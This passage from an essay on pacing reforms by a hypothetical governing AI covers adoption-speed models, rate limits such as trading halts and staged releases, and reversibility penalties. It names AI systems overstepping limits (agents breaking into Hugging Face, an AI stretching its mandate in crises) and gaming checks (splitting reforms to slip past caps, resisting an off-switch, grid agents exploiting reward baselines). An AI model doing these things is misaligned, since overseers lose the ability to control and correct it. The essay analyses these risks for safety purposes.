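A limited trial solves this problem. If only 1% of the country adopts the reform, the country can lose at most 0.3 instead of 30. But the results still take about twenty years, because the children in the trial have to grow up. With a 22-year delay, the trial followed by an informed decision is worth 0.8 at a discount factor of 0.9 and 4.1 at 0.97, almost the same as in the table.

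*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) compares the same three choices for a company considering AI. Waiting keeps the company's options open but teaches it nothing about its own organisation, while a pilot keeps options open and teaches it something at limited cost. The best trial need not be tiny. In *An irreversible investment problem with a learning-by-doing feature*, Ekström, Kitapbayev and colleagues (2024) studied an investor who learns faster by investing more, and proved that under some conditions the best plan is to invest gradually. Hanemann (1989) had already found, in *Information and the concept of option value*, that some conclusions of the original theory change once partial development is possible.

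### Learning by doing and learning by waiting

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, shows that the optimal rate depends heavily on where evidence of harm comes from. In *learning by doing*, harm appears only through use, and wider use makes it more likely to appear. In *learning by waiting*, which he calls "lab learning", evidence arrives over time regardless of how widely the AI is used.

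His model has two periods. Suppose the reform is worth +10 or −30 per period at full scale, with the same odds as before and a discount factor of 0.9. Under learning by doing, the chance of detecting a real harm equals the share of the country that uses the reform. Under learning by waiting, suppose the truth always appears after one period. The table shows the best scale for the first period, with the value of the whole plan in brackets.

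| | Harm shows only through use | Harm shows with time |
|---|---|---|
| Government can withdraw the reform | 100% (9.2) | 100% (9.2) |
| Government can't withdraw it | 69% (4.3) | 0% (7.2) |

A government that can withdraw the reform should start everywhere, because the average result is positive even before it learns anything. If it can't withdraw the reform, the best choice depends on how it can learn the effects. If it will learn them even without introducing the reform, it should hold off completely. If it can learn them only by exposing people to the reform, it should start with about two-thirds of the country.

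Learning by doing can even justify a reform that looks bad on average. If the chance of harm were 26%, a government unable to learn would refuse the irreversible reform, yet in Gans's model it should try it on nearly half the country. For a reform it could withdraw, it should start everywhere as long as the chance of harm was below about 39%. (Two formulas in the manuscript don't follow from its own payoff functions, so these figures come from the payoff functions.)

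Gans does not specify how long a period lasts, but for slow harms it would be long. With an annual discount factor of 0.9 and periods longer than about ten years, the 69% in the table would rise to 100%. The model exaggerates this effect because it ends after two periods, so even a permanent harm lasts only one period after the government discovers it. But it still gives the same awkward result as the first example, that very late information hardly affects today's best decision.

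Gans also explains that laboratory tests can miss social harms because they can measure a technology's direct effects but not what happens when everyone adapts to it. A new social media algorithm may look harmless in a short test and change people's behaviour later. He concludes that faster adoption would reveal such harms sooner. But if a harm takes a childhood to develop, having more users would make the evidence clearer but wouldn't make it appear any sooner.

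### Why a careful planner goes slowly

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, reach a more cautious conclusion because they assume that society learns by waiting. In their model, a new technology can spread through every sector of an economy and might cause a disaster. If it does, some of the sectors that have adopted it can't switch back. In their example, which is close to the school case, secondary schools might be unable to stop using language models even after it became clear that the models harmed learning.

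Each year without a disaster makes one less likely. In one numerical example, the initial probability of a disaster is 20%, and if one is coming, it takes twenty years on average to arrive. The probability falls to about 8% after twenty years without a disaster and to about 3% after forty. The best plan is to adopt the technology slowly at first, starting with the sectors where it could do the least damage, and speed up as the probability of a disaster falls.

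They assume that the old technology improves by 2% a year, that half the sectors using the new one can't switch back, and that damage would be one to five times a sector's output. Full adoption takes about forty years if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, and almost sixty if it improves by 3.8%. According to their formula, the first sector switches in about year 18 in the slower case and year 9 in the faster one. Adoption starts earlier in the faster case because the technology's advantage grows sooner, but finishes later because a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong. Fast growth also makes a short delay matter less overall. Where possible damage is small compared with output, faster improvement justifies faster adoption instead.

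Even a planner who counts every harm makes these choices, so good intentions don't remove the reason to go slowly. Companies in the model go faster because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt the technology in the wrong order, starting in sectors where the harm falls mostly on other people. A governing AI with incomplete values could make a similar mistake by starting with reforms whose harms it doesn't count.

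Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing companies for the harm they ignore. Such taxes would mean little to a government, but their other proposal, a *regulatory sandbox*, is easier to apply to one. Sectors with low potential damage may adopt the technology freely, while the others have to wait until a set date. For example, a legislature could let an AI reorganise parking permits at once and keep it out of schools for twenty years. The sandbox works only if the legislature already knows roughly which areas are dangerous.

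The assumption that time alone brings evidence is a serious problem for slow harms. If a harm can't show until twenty years after a reform begins, the absence of visible harm during those years is no evidence of safety. A government that followed the example would still lower its estimate from 20% to 8% and widen the reform. It should count years without visible harm as evidence only after the first affected people are old enough to show the harm. Acemoglu and Lensman leave learning from early adoption to future work.

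### The adaptive speed limit

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines both kinds of learning, from growing scale and from passing time. In the model, a company decides in each period how far to scale up a technology that is either good or bad for society, and it can never scale back. Some side effects appear only after both enough use and enough time, as in the school case. The company knows at least as much as the regulator, which doesn't know what else the company has learned or how heavily the company weighs its own gains.

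An *adaptive speed limit* is a cap on the technology's scale in each period. The company can choose any scale up to the cap without penalty, but the penalty for exceeding it is prohibitive. The regulator sets the cap at the scale it would choose if it controlled the technology itself and had only its own information. The cap rises faster after good news and can stop rising after bad news, but it never falls, because nobody can undo the existing scale.

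The first theorem is that no tax or other payment scheme gives society a better worst-case result than the speed limit, across everything the company might know and every preference the model allows. If the company knows nothing that the regulator doesn't, no scheme can beat the regulator's own best plan. The speed limit always does at least as well as that plan. A company that goes as fast as the cap allows follows the plan exactly, and one that goes slower has probably seen bad news or is waiting for more information. The model assumes that the company is more willing to take risks than society is, so any risk that makes the company hold back is an even stronger reason for society to hold back.

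The second theorem concerns whether a regulator will keep to its announced policy. A regulator might announce a strict rule and later prefer to relax it, and a company that expects this will behave differently from the start. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, if the technology has a finite number of possible scales, the adaptive speed limit is the only worst-case-optimal policy that the regulator never has reason to replace later. Here, a regulator has reason to replace a policy only if another would do at least as well in every possible case and better in some.

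They also consider time spent making a technology safer. If people can make a bad technology good by working on its risks, waiting is useful even when nobody learns anything from it, and both theorems still hold. For a governing AI, this might mean delaying tutoring until schools find another way for children to practise working together.

The theorems do not give a number for the limit. To calculate one, the regulator has to start with a probability that the technology is harmful and know how its evidence will improve with scale and time. Governments and companies have rarely set their actual caps this way.

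An absence of bad news is also easy to overinterpret. Koh and Sanguanmoo wrote in June 2026 that a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI experiments seemed premature, partly because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm. A few weeks later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, after warning signs that had begun in May. The break-in shows how quickly a judgment based on an absence of harm can become outdated, though it doesn't show that the letter was right.

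### When the government is the one with the accelerator

A governing AI may be its own regulator, but the theorems apply only if somebody else sets the cap, sees how far the AI has gone and can stop it. If voters or a court set the cap using figures from the AI, a harm that the AI doesn't measure will never affect the cap. They would need evidence of their own, such as surveys by an independent office.

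The AI's errors may also differ from those of a profit-seeking company. Koh and Sanguanmoo assume that the company and society agree on whether a technology is good or bad, and disagree only about how much each outcome matters. What a cap achieves for a governing AI depends on the error:

- **No error.** An AI with the right values and better information than its supervisors would have done better without a cap. The cap is the price of protection against an AI that only seems to have the right values.
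- **A missing harm.** An AI that doesn't count a harm will always go as fast as the cap allows. Society then gets the result its supervisors would have chosen for themselves, so the guarantee still holds.
- **Good mistaken for bad.** An AI might hold back helpful reforms and push harmful ones up to the cap. The guarantee fails, because going slowly is no longer a sign that caution is warranted.

A speed limit protects well against an AI that is too eager to act, but poorly against one that misjudges which reforms are good, because it can't make the AI carry out a good reform it has wrongly rejected.

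The model also has one technology, which is either good or bad, while a government makes thousands of reforms that affect each other. A separate cap on each reform could miss harm from a combination of them, as with the clinic and the bus route.

### What delay costs people alive now

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) argues that delaying superintelligence can be deadly, because about 170,000 people die every day and a superintelligence might prevent most deaths from disease and ageing. He compares launching one to risky heart surgery, which can be worthwhile because the untreated disease is also dangerous.

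In his simplest calculation, people alive today have an average of 40 years left. If superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Launching it would then raise life expectancy as long as the chance that it killed everyone was below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

That figure depends on the assumption of an enormous gain. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the threshold would be 33%. A reform that added one year would justify at most a 2.4% risk of killing everyone, and few ordinary reforms add even that much. Bostrom's argument therefore supports a governing AI's everyday reforms much more weakly than it supports a cure for ageing.

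He then allows the risk to fall as safety research continues. The best delay is usually no more than a few years, unless the initial risk is very high and progress is slow. Both very fast and very slow progress favour an early launch, the first because a short wait is enough and the second because waiting gains little. If the risk is extreme and hardly falls at all, the best choice is never to launch. The same reasoning applies to a reform whose harms take decades to appear. A government that can't learn in a reasonable time should act or abandon the idea, because postponing it indefinitely has the same result as abandoning it and uses more resources.

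In a later version of his model, developers test the system while making it safer. They launch early if it keeps passing and later if it keeps failing, which works better than any fixed launch date. This resembles an adaptive speed limit, but it needs tests that produce results within months or a few years.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers only people who are already alive and leaves future generations to later work. In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, one critic expected people to quote its calculation in favour of acceleration even though it sets aside most moral and practical problems. The reply was that the view is only one part of a more complete ethics. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom calls the accelerationism he sees in the paper abhorrent in present circumstances. The restriction to living people matters a great deal in the school case, because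 most of those harmed by a permanent mistake would not yet have been born.

Under many of his assumptions, Bostrom favours rapid development followed by a short pause just before launch, when researchers can study the finished system. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) examines when a late pause is better than an early one. An early pause is better if research is equally productive at every stage and its findings stay useful. Waiting is better only if more advanced systems make the research more productive and early findings would have become outdated. Even then, the danger that builds up during the pause may cancel the benefit. A government that stopped halfway through a programme of reforms would have this problem, because the harmful reforms already in force would keep doing damage while researchers looked for them.

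### Growth as a way out of danger

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that speeding up technology can make humanity safer overall. Faster growth shortens the time spent at each dangerous level of technology, and it makes societies richer and so willing to give up more for safety. In their model, acceleration usually raises the total risk only if policy fails badly or the acceleration itself is dangerous. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) add that if a risky technology already exists, stagnation isn't safe, and the growth rate that minimises total risk is typically above zero and may be high.

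For example, suppose a society runs a 1% risk of catastrophe each year until it develops a vaccine. The total risk is about 39% if that takes fifty years and about 22% if it takes twenty-five.

But some dangers come from moving to a new level of technology rather than from time spent at the old one. In the forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a commenter objected to an earlier version of the model, arguing that if growth stopped for a thousand years, the risk should fall because nobody would be inventing new dangers. A sudden leap through all future technology would also seem risky, however little time it took.

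When an AI governs, slow-accumulating harms come mostly from the new steps it takes, so moving faster adds to them. But faster reform helps with dangers that already exist, so the right pace depends on how harmful the present situation is.

### When the old arrangement is harmful too

Existing harms also accumulate while a reform waits. Suppose the old schools leave one pupil in twenty unable to read properly. With 500,000 children starting each year, a 22-year delay would put another 550,000 through schools that fail to teach them to read properly. A rule that slowed every change equally could also have prolonged the American phase-out of leaded petrol.

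An invented example shows how these costs compare. A government plans 1,000 reforms that will together remove an old harm in equal steps. One reform in a hundred is a mistake that does one unit of harm a year, and it takes 20 years to find and correct. Once the first mistakes come to light, the government learns how to avoid such mistakes in later reforms. If it makes r reforms a year and the old harm costs c units a year, the total harm is

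c × 1,000 / (2r) + 0.01 × r × 20²

The first term is the old harm that remains while the programme runs. The second is the number of mistakes made in the first 20 years, multiplied by the 20 years each one lasts. The formula applies if the programme takes at least 20 years. If the government makes all 1,000 reforms at once, the old harm ends immediately, but ten mistakes each last 20 years and do a total of 200 units of harm.

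| Old harm per year | Best pace | Length of programme | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 units | 10 reforms a year | 100 years | 80 |
| 3.2 units | 20 reforms a year | 50 years | 160 |
| More than 5 units | All at once | None | 200 |

At the slower paces, an old harm four times as large justifies going twice as fast. Once the old harm exceeds 5 units a year, it is so large that waiting to learn from mistakes isn't worthwhile, and the best pace jumps from 25 reforms a year to all of them at once.

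A mistake also takes longer to find among 1,000 simultaneous reforms, which weakens the case for acting at once. If detection under the sudden programme took 30 years instead of 20, its total harm would be 300 units, and a gradual programme would be better unless the old harm exceeded about 11 units a year.

The case for going slowly depends on the government learning from its early mistakes. If it kept making them at the same rate, a slow programme would be worse than a fast one, because it would produce the same ten mistakes, each lasting 20 years, and leave the old harm in place for longer.

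## Rate limits: how they work and what they have achieved

Stock markets, drug companies and some parliaments already use *rate limits*, or caps on the pace of change. Different caps help with different parts of the detection delay. Most existing ones deal with harms that appear within minutes or a few years.

### Four things to cap

| What the cap limits | In the school case | What it helps with |
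|---|---|---|
| Size of each step | Replace a fifth of class teaching | Limits how far a mistake goes before its results arrive |
| Number of steps at once | Reform schools this year and policing later | Finding the cause |
| Share of people affected | Start with 2% of schools | Limits the harm and provides a comparison group |
| Wait between decision and effect | Publish the order a year in advance | Lets outsiders object before any harm begins |

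Capping the share of people affected helps most in the school case. If 2% of schools adopted tutoring, 10,000 children a year would start under the flawed system. By year thirty, 300,000 children would have started under it, compared with 15 million under the national reform.

Capping the size of a step makes any harm it causes smaller and so harder to detect. In the earlier survey example, halving the harm more than doubled the time needed to detect it. A large change for a few people is therefore easier to judge than a small change for everyone.

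### Trading halts

The most closely studied caps are trading halts, which stop a stock market when prices fall too far in a day. On 6 May 2010 American share prices plunged and largely recovered within minutes, but they didn't fall far enough to trigger the halts then in force. *Price discovery during market wide circuit breakers part 1* (IEX, 2020) reports a consensus afterwards that a halt would have been better. The exchanges lowered the thresholds and began to measure falls by the S&P 500 instead of the Dow Jones. Falls of 7% and 13% from the previous day's close now each stop trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 20% ends it for the day.

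The 7% halt tripped four times in March 2020, as COVID-19 spread. Three of the halts came within six minutes of the opening, one of them after one second. *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker ("MWCB") Working Group* (2021) concludes that the halts calmed the market without causing harm, since prices became steadier soon after trading resumed. But prices might have settled anyway, and the working group consisted of exchanges, which run the halts, and trading firms, which trade under them.

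Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, found that a trading halt can speed up the selling it is supposed to stop. In their model, investors sell before a halt starts because they don't want to be stuck with their shares during it. Their selling pushes the market closer to the threshold that triggers a halt, which makes others sell too. Economists call this the *magnet effect*. Trading in S&P 500 futures between 2013 and 2020 fits the model, with larger price swings and heavier trading as the market approached a threshold.

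China had a worse experience with market-wide halts. It introduced them in January 2016 with a 5% threshold, they were triggered on two of the first four days, and the authorities soon abolished them, according to Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, a study of those two days by Wang, Kim and colleagues, also reports that the halts failed.

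Other researchers found no rush to sell. The WFE, the international trade body for exchanges, reports that traders in March 2020 tended to hold back just before the halts. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* finds that prices were more volatile just after trading resumed, but that the halts encouraged people to buy the hardest-hit shares and helped steady the market overall. Studies of Chinese trading also conflict. *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018) finds that trading calms down as a share nears its daily price limit, while *The illiquidity network of stocks in China's market crash* (2020) finds evidence of a magnet effect. Six market-wide halts in two countries are too few to settle the question.

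The magnet effect requires a threshold that people can see coming and a reason to act before it is reached. A fixed cap on reforms per year has no such threshold, but a rule that froze all reform when public complaints reached a certain level would have one. Ministers and lobbyists could then hurry their projects through as complaints rose. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* suggests, based on a model, that markets could partly remedy this by triggering halts according to the size of price swings instead of the price level. A government could similarly freeze reform when there were signs that its checks had broken down, such as missing survey data.

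### Small steps by central banks

Central banks face a much longer delay than stock exchanges. Havranek and Rusnak (2013) combined 67 studies and found that, after a bank tightens policy, prices take 29 months on average to reach their lowest point. In developed economies this takes 25 to 50 months.

Central banks usually respond by moving in small steps. In his speech *Gradualism*, Bernanke (2004), then a governor of the US Federal Reserve, described how the Fed had cut its interest rate by 5.5 percentage points between January 2001 and June 2003, in thirteen cuts of a quarter or half a point each.

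Those cuts took about 29 months, the same as the average lag. If cuts work as slowly as rises, the Fed made the last cut at about the time the first had its full effect on prices. It moved in small steps but, like a Smith predictor, acted on forecasts instead of waiting for each step's results.

The usual argument for small steps comes from Brainard (1967), in *Uncertainty and the effectiveness of policy*. A policymaker who is unsure how strongly a policy works should use less of it. Suppose a government wants to shorten hospital waits by 20 days, and each new clinic shortens them by 2 days on average. If the government were sure of that figure, it should build ten clinics. But suppose the effect per clinic is uncertain, with a standard deviation of 2 days, and is the same for every clinic. With n clinics, the average squared miss is

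(20 − 2n)² + (2n)²

The first term is the expected shortfall, and the second is the uncertainty, which grows with every clinic. The total is smallest at five clinics, where it is 200, compared with 400 at ten. In general, the government should do m²/(m² + s²) of what it would do if it were certain of the effect, where m is the average effect and s is its standard deviation.

This calculation implies that a government should do less, but not that it should spread the work over time. *Partial Adjustment As Optimal Response in a Dynamic Brainard Model* extends the calculation to many periods and finds that gradual adjustment is then best.

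*A Pitfall of Cautiousness in Monetary Policy* (Dupraz, Guilloux-Nefussi and Penalver, 2019) shows how caution can backfire when people expect it. If inflation is falling and firms know the central bank will respond weakly, they expect lower inflation, and that expectation pushes inflation down further. The bank may end up making the large rate cuts it had hoped to avoid, with inflation still below target. A governing AI known for gentle corrections could have the same problem with polluters, who would have less reason to clean up early.

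Dupraz and colleagues also list cases in which uncertainty calls for stronger action, such as when policymakers don't know how persistent inflation is. In the speech *Monetary policy and the Great Volatility*, Schnabel (2022), a member of the European Central Bank's board, argued for forceful action when inflation was high. The Hill reports that she preferred it even at the risk of lower growth and higher unemployment. Similarly, in control theory, a harm that feeds on itself outgrows any correction that is too weak. Small steps are therefore better suited to new reforms than to fighting a harm that is already growing.

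### Trials and staged releases

Drug companies cap the share of people exposed to a new drug, typically by testing it on a few dozen volunteers, then on hundreds of patients, and then often on thousands. If none of 3,000 patients has a particular side effect, its true rate is probably below about one in 1,000. A side effect that occurs in one patient in 10,000 would probably appear only after approval, when millions of people take the drug.

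Larger trials would catch more rare side effects, but not the ones that take years to appear. Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in 2004, five years after its approval in the United States, when a long trial found more heart attacks and strokes among people who took it. Doctors prescribed DES, a synthetic hormone, to pregnant women from the 1940s. In 1971 researchers linked it to a rare cancer in some of the women's daughters, who were in their teens and early twenties. No trial could have found this harm until the daughters grew up. The effects of DES took about as long to appear as those of the school reform, though these two drug cases don't show how long safety problems usually take to surface.

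Software companies use the same method over hours or days. They send an update to a small share of users, watch for trouble, and then widen the release. If CrowdStrike had sent its faulty update to 1% of the affected computers first and waited two hours, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million, provided its monitors noticed the problem just as quickly. The method did not prevent the release of the flattering version of GPT-4o, which users liked in a small trial.

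Each stage has to last longer than the harm takes to appear and be noticed. Suppose a government introduced the school reform in 1% of schools, then 10%, then all of them, and waited 22 years after each of the first two stages. The reform would reach every school after 44 years.

### Compulsory waits

Many blockchain projects let token holders vote on changes to the program that controls the project's money. Some add a *timelock*, a compulsory wait between a successful vote and the change it approves. During the wait, users can read the new code and withdraw their money if they don't like it.

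The digital currency project Beanstalk had an emergency route without this wait. In April 2022 an attacker proposed changes that would send the project's funds to an account he controlled. A day later, in a single transaction, he borrowed enough money to gain more than two-thirds of the voting power, approved his proposal, took the funds and repaid the loan. A timelock would have given users and developers time to react to the vote. But the proposal had already been public for a day and nobody stopped it, so a wait helps only if someone competent reviews the pending changes.

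Some constitutions impose a much longer wait. In Sweden and Finland, parliament normally has to approve a constitutional amendment twice, with an election in between. Before the second vote, voters can replace the politicians who proposed it, so a short-lived majority can't rewrite the constitution. The effect of these requirements is hard to judge because nobody can observe the amendments that politicians never attempted.

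These waits give people time to notice bad intentions, drafting errors and weak support, but they can't reveal harms that nobody foresees. A compulsory wait that also applies to repeals lengthens the total delay before a harmful reform is undone, so a government should be able to withdraw a recent reform at once.

### Setting a cap for a governing AI

An AI's mistakes in force before the first correction equal the error rate p, times the number of reforms a year r, times the total delay D. If its supervisors decide that they can tolerate M such mistakes, the cap is

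r = M / (p × D)

The table assumes that one reform in a hundred is harmful and that the supervisors tolerate ten uncorrected mistakes in each class of reform.

| Class of reform | Longest plausible total delay | Cap |
|---|---|---|
| Permits and forms | 1 year | 1,000 a year |
| Hospital appointments | 4 years | 250 a year |
| Schools and childhood | 30 years | 33 a year |

The AI could make 1,283 reforms a year with about 30 uncorrected mistakes in force. The legislature in the first example had the same number of uncorrected mistakes while making only 100 changes a year, all in areas with a thirty-year delay. The AI can go faster because it sorts reforms by delay.

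This also makes it important to sort reforms correctly. If the AI classed school reforms as permits and made 1,000 a year, about 300 uncorrected mistakes would be in force by year thirty. The supervisors should therefore use the longest delay that anyone can plausibly argue for, and move a reform to a faster class only when there is evidence that its harms would show quickly.

They can adjust the cap as evidence arrives. Suppose they treat their 1% guess as if they had already seen 100 reforms, one of which did harm. The cap stays at 33 a year until the first results arrive. After three years the AI has made about 100 school reforms, and by year 25 their results are known. If none did harm, the estimate falls to one in 200 and the cap doubles to 67 a year. If two did harm, the estimate rises to three in 200 and the cap falls to 22.

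A shorter delay would also justify a higher cap. If researchers confirmed that some measure of playground behavior predicts adult cooperation, they might cut the total delay from thirty years to ten, which would raise the cap to 100 a year.

### Emergencies, splitting, rivals and guesswork

In a pandemic, a government may need to make hundreds of changes in a week, so any rate limit needs an emergency exception. Finland's parliament, for example, can skip the intervening election if five-sixths of the votes cast declare an amendment urgent. Such exceptions can be abused, as one was in the Beanstalk attack. Rost (2026) writes in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that Roman dictators held emergency power for at most six months, while modern emergency powers have tended to outlast their emergencies. A capable AI would strengthen this tendency, because its success in a crisis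 would make people more willing to approve what it had done.

A safer exemption from the cap would let someone other than the AI declare the emergency. Emergency reforms would expire after a few months unless they were adopted under the ordinary cap. This would protect less well against a measure that does lasting damage before it expires.

An AI could also get around a cap on the size of each reform by splitting a large reform into many small ones. If the cap instead limits the number of reforms, the AI has an incentive to combine them, and could pack a thousand changes into one reform. The cap therefore has to cover both the number of reforms and the size of their combined effect over several years. The spending cap on the beer-game agents applied to a running total, so they couldn't evade it by placing smaller orders. But the effects of reforms are much harder to add up than money, especially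 when the reforms affect each other.

A country that limits its AI could also fall behind one that doesn't. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe the same problem among AI companies, where each can slow its own work but none can slow the others. The danger is real in defence and industry, where a lead of a few months can matter. It is weaker for schools, because a rival's gains from reforming them would also take a generation to appear. A cautious country could even watch a rival's reforms and copy whatever worked, though this would fail if every country waited for another to go first.

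Good evidence supports the objection that caps are guesswork. Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter (2024), in *Circuit breakers and market runs*, write that trading halts are poorly understood and that the best way to set them is often unclear. US regulators have both tightened and loosened their thresholds since 1988. Experts who struggle to set limits when the delay is minutes will do no better when it is decades.

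A rough guess at the best cap may still be good enough. In the earlier example of 1,000 planned reforms, with an old harm of 3.2 units a year, the best pace was 20 reforms a year, and the total harm was 160 units. At either 10 or 40 reforms a year, the total is 200, so a cap that is wrong by a factor of two in either direction causes only 25% more harm than the best one. But at 5 a year, the total rises to 340, so a cap that is wrong by a factor of four more than doubles the harm.

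### Who enforces the cap?

Rost argues that the usual ways of holding an authority to account assume that its overseers are roughly as capable as it is. Legislators can hold a central bank to account because they can see whether inflation is on target, question the bank's leaders and replace them. If one of these checks is weak, the others still work. With a far more capable AI, all the checks depend on the overseers being able to judge its performance, so they would fail together. The power to overrule the AI does little good if nobody can tell when to use it. Rost's argument comes from political theory, and he hasn't tested it. It applies even to an AI that tries to follow its mandate.

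A cap on the number of reforms is less vulnerable to this than most rules, because a clerk can count the orders that took effect this month without understanding them, and courts and paymasters can refuse to carry out any beyond the limit. But the clerk can't tell how large a reform's effects will be, or whether it counts as a permit reform or a school reform. The AI could also change schools without issuing an order, for example by advising every head teacher to do the same thing.

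The AI might not need to break the cap if it could persuade people to raise it. Rost describes three ways in which a capable system's powers would grow:

- Legislatures see that it does well and hand it more areas to run.
- It steps outside its mandate in a crisis, and people approve afterwards.
- The boundaries between areas are vague, so it can always find a reason to cross them.

Each extension could look reasonable. The two-vote rule offers some protection, because Parliament could lower the cap with one vote but would need two votes, with an election between them, to raise it.

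Rost also suggests that several AI systems with different goals could check each other. They would have to differ in more than their goals, since copies of one model can make the same mistakes, as they did in the beer game.

People would still need the power to stop the AI, and they would have to be willing to use that power. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose giving each AI company an outside supervisor who can halt certain actions and whom the company doesn't pay and can't dismiss. As a warning, they cite the bank Credit Suisse, which collapsed over a weekend in 2023. The Swiss regulator had broad powers over the bank and had raised concerns about it for years, but it never used its strongest power.

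Rehearsals make it more likely that a stop will work. The American stock markets test their trading halts four times a year, and each exchange has to join at least two of the tests. Even so, the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (MWCB) Working Group found that the main futures exchange stopped trading about a minute late in each of the March 2020 halts, because its staff stopped it manually after a conference call. About 4,400 contracts were traded during those delays.

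Rosenbacke and colleagues would also make companies publish how long each new generation of AI took to build and how long an independent team took to complete a review that it had specified in advance. They treat the gap between the two times only as a warning sign, and don't claim that checking should take less time than building. They care more about *review debt*, which builds up when a company moves on to the next system before anyone has resolved the important questions about the last one. Each company would have to announce in advance which checks it must finish before it takes the next step.

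For a governing AI, the clocks would compare the time to enact a reform with the time to check it. The school reform would take one month to enact and 22 years to check. Review debt would be the number of reforms in force that nobody has finished checking. If the AI enacted 33 such school reforms a year, review debt would level off at about 730.

Supervisors could cap that number directly and let the AI start a new reform only when an earlier one had passed its review. The pace of reform would then adjust without anyone changing the cap. If better early signs cut the time needed to check a reform from 22 years to 11, the AI could make 66 reforms a year, and if reviews fell behind, it would have to slow down.

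The AI would then have a reason to press for quicker and easier reviews. Rosenbacke and colleagues want an independent body to define a complete review before it begins, as medical researchers register in advance what will count as success in a trial. They admit that a review can finish on time and still be wrong. For the school reform, the definition would have to include a survey of 26-year-olds. If the supervisors wrote that down at the start, a later government would find it harder to accept good test scores instead.

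## Reversibility requirements: what can be undone, and at what cost

A rate limit controls how many mistakes are in force when evidence of harm appears, but somebody still has to undo them. A *reversibility requirement* allows a change only if the government keeps a tested and affordable way of undoing it. How well this protects people depends on what counts as undoing a change.

### Three degrees of undoing

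A government can restore the old rule, restore the conditions people lived in under that rule, or compensate people for what it can't restore. Repealing a policy may restore only the old rule.

China ended its one-child policy in January 2016 by letting all couples have two children. Births rose for a year and then fell, and by 2023 they were about half the 2016 number. They would probably have fallen anyway, as they have in neighbouring countries that never had such a limit. But ending the policy could not supply the adults who were never born, or remove the surplus of men that the policy had helped to create. The state pays an allowance to parents whose only child has died, but this does not reverse their loss.

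| What the government does | In the school case | How long it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Restores the rule | Orders schools to return to class teaching | A month |
| Restores the conditions | Rehires and retrains teachers and rebuilds classes | Four years |
| Compensates people | Pays for training or support for up to 15 million former pupils | Decades |

### Measuring lost options

AI researchers have tried to express reversibility as a number that an AI can weigh against its task. Their early work used simulated agents in tiny grid worlds. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the agent's reward:

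total reward = task reward − β × deviation

The deviation measures how far the agent has moved the world from a baseline, and β sets how heavily that counts against the task reward. A large enough reward can still justify an irreversible act, such as breaking eggs to make an omelette. An agent that only has to cross a room can walk around a vase instead of breaking it.

*Relative reachability* measures how much harder each possible state of the world has become to reach than it would be from the baseline, and averages the losses. A simpler penalty, based only on whether the agent can still get back to the baseline, would give every irreversible act the maximum penalty, so breaking a hundred vases would be penalized no more than breaking one.

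Suppose a country could have three school systems: class teaching, tutoring or a mixture. If the government keeps class teaching, it can still choose any of the three. Just after the tutoring reform, it still has enough class teachers to choose any of them, so the penalty is zero if we ignore the time a switch takes. Once the last class teachers have retired, it has lost two of the three options, so the penalty is 2/3.

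The choice of baseline mattered as much as the choice of measure. Krakovna and colleagues built a toy restaurant where a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer. Agents that compared the world with its starting state took the sushi off the belt to stop the customer from eating it, because eating is irreversible. In another test, agents earned a reward for saving a vase from falling off a belt. When the baseline was a world in which the agent had never acted, some agents saved the vase, collected the reward and put the vase back on the belt to break.

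A *stepwise* baseline, the state that would have resulted if the agent had skipped only its latest action, removed both incentives. But it can miss delayed damage. If an agent puts a vase on the belt and the vase breaks later, the baseline by then includes the broken vase. Krakovna and colleagues therefore simulate the future with and without each action. For the school reform, that simulation would have to cover at least twenty years. The exact method also compares every pair of possible states, which is impractical for anything larger than a grid world.

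Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed *attainable utility preservation*. The agent receives a set of extra goals, which can be random, and pays a penalty whenever an action changes how well it could pursue them:

reward − λ × (total change in ability) / (total ability if it does nothing)

Suppose an AI could score 10 on each of two extra goals if it did nothing, and 8 and 11 after a reform. The scores change by 2 and 1, a total of 3, compared with a combined score of 20 for doing nothing. With λ at 0.67, the default value Turner and colleagues used, the AI subtracts 0.67 × 3/20, or about 0.10, from the reform's reward.

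The penalty covers gains as well as losses because an agent that avoids being shut down becomes better able to pursue almost any goal, so a penalty on losses alone would not deter it from disabling its off-switch. In five grid worlds that tested for different mistakes, the full method passed every test, relative reachability passed three and an ordinary agent passed two. Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five if it used the same baseline and also penalised gains. Krakovna and colleagues note that penalising gains also discourages improvements.

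Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli's *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) applied the method to SafeLife, a game with billions of possible states. The agents caused 28% to about 75% of an ordinary agent's side effects, depending on the task, and matched or beat its task reward on three of the four tasks. When λ was too high, the agent stopped moving.

Penalizing an AI for changes in its ability to achieve random goals can protect things that nobody thought to list, because a broken machine or a missing skill gets in the way of many goals at once. This is attractive when an AI's values leave something out. But a government has to protect people's abilities, and the penalty measures only the AI's. If adults forgot how to settle quarrels, an AI that could settle any quarrel itself would not be penalized.

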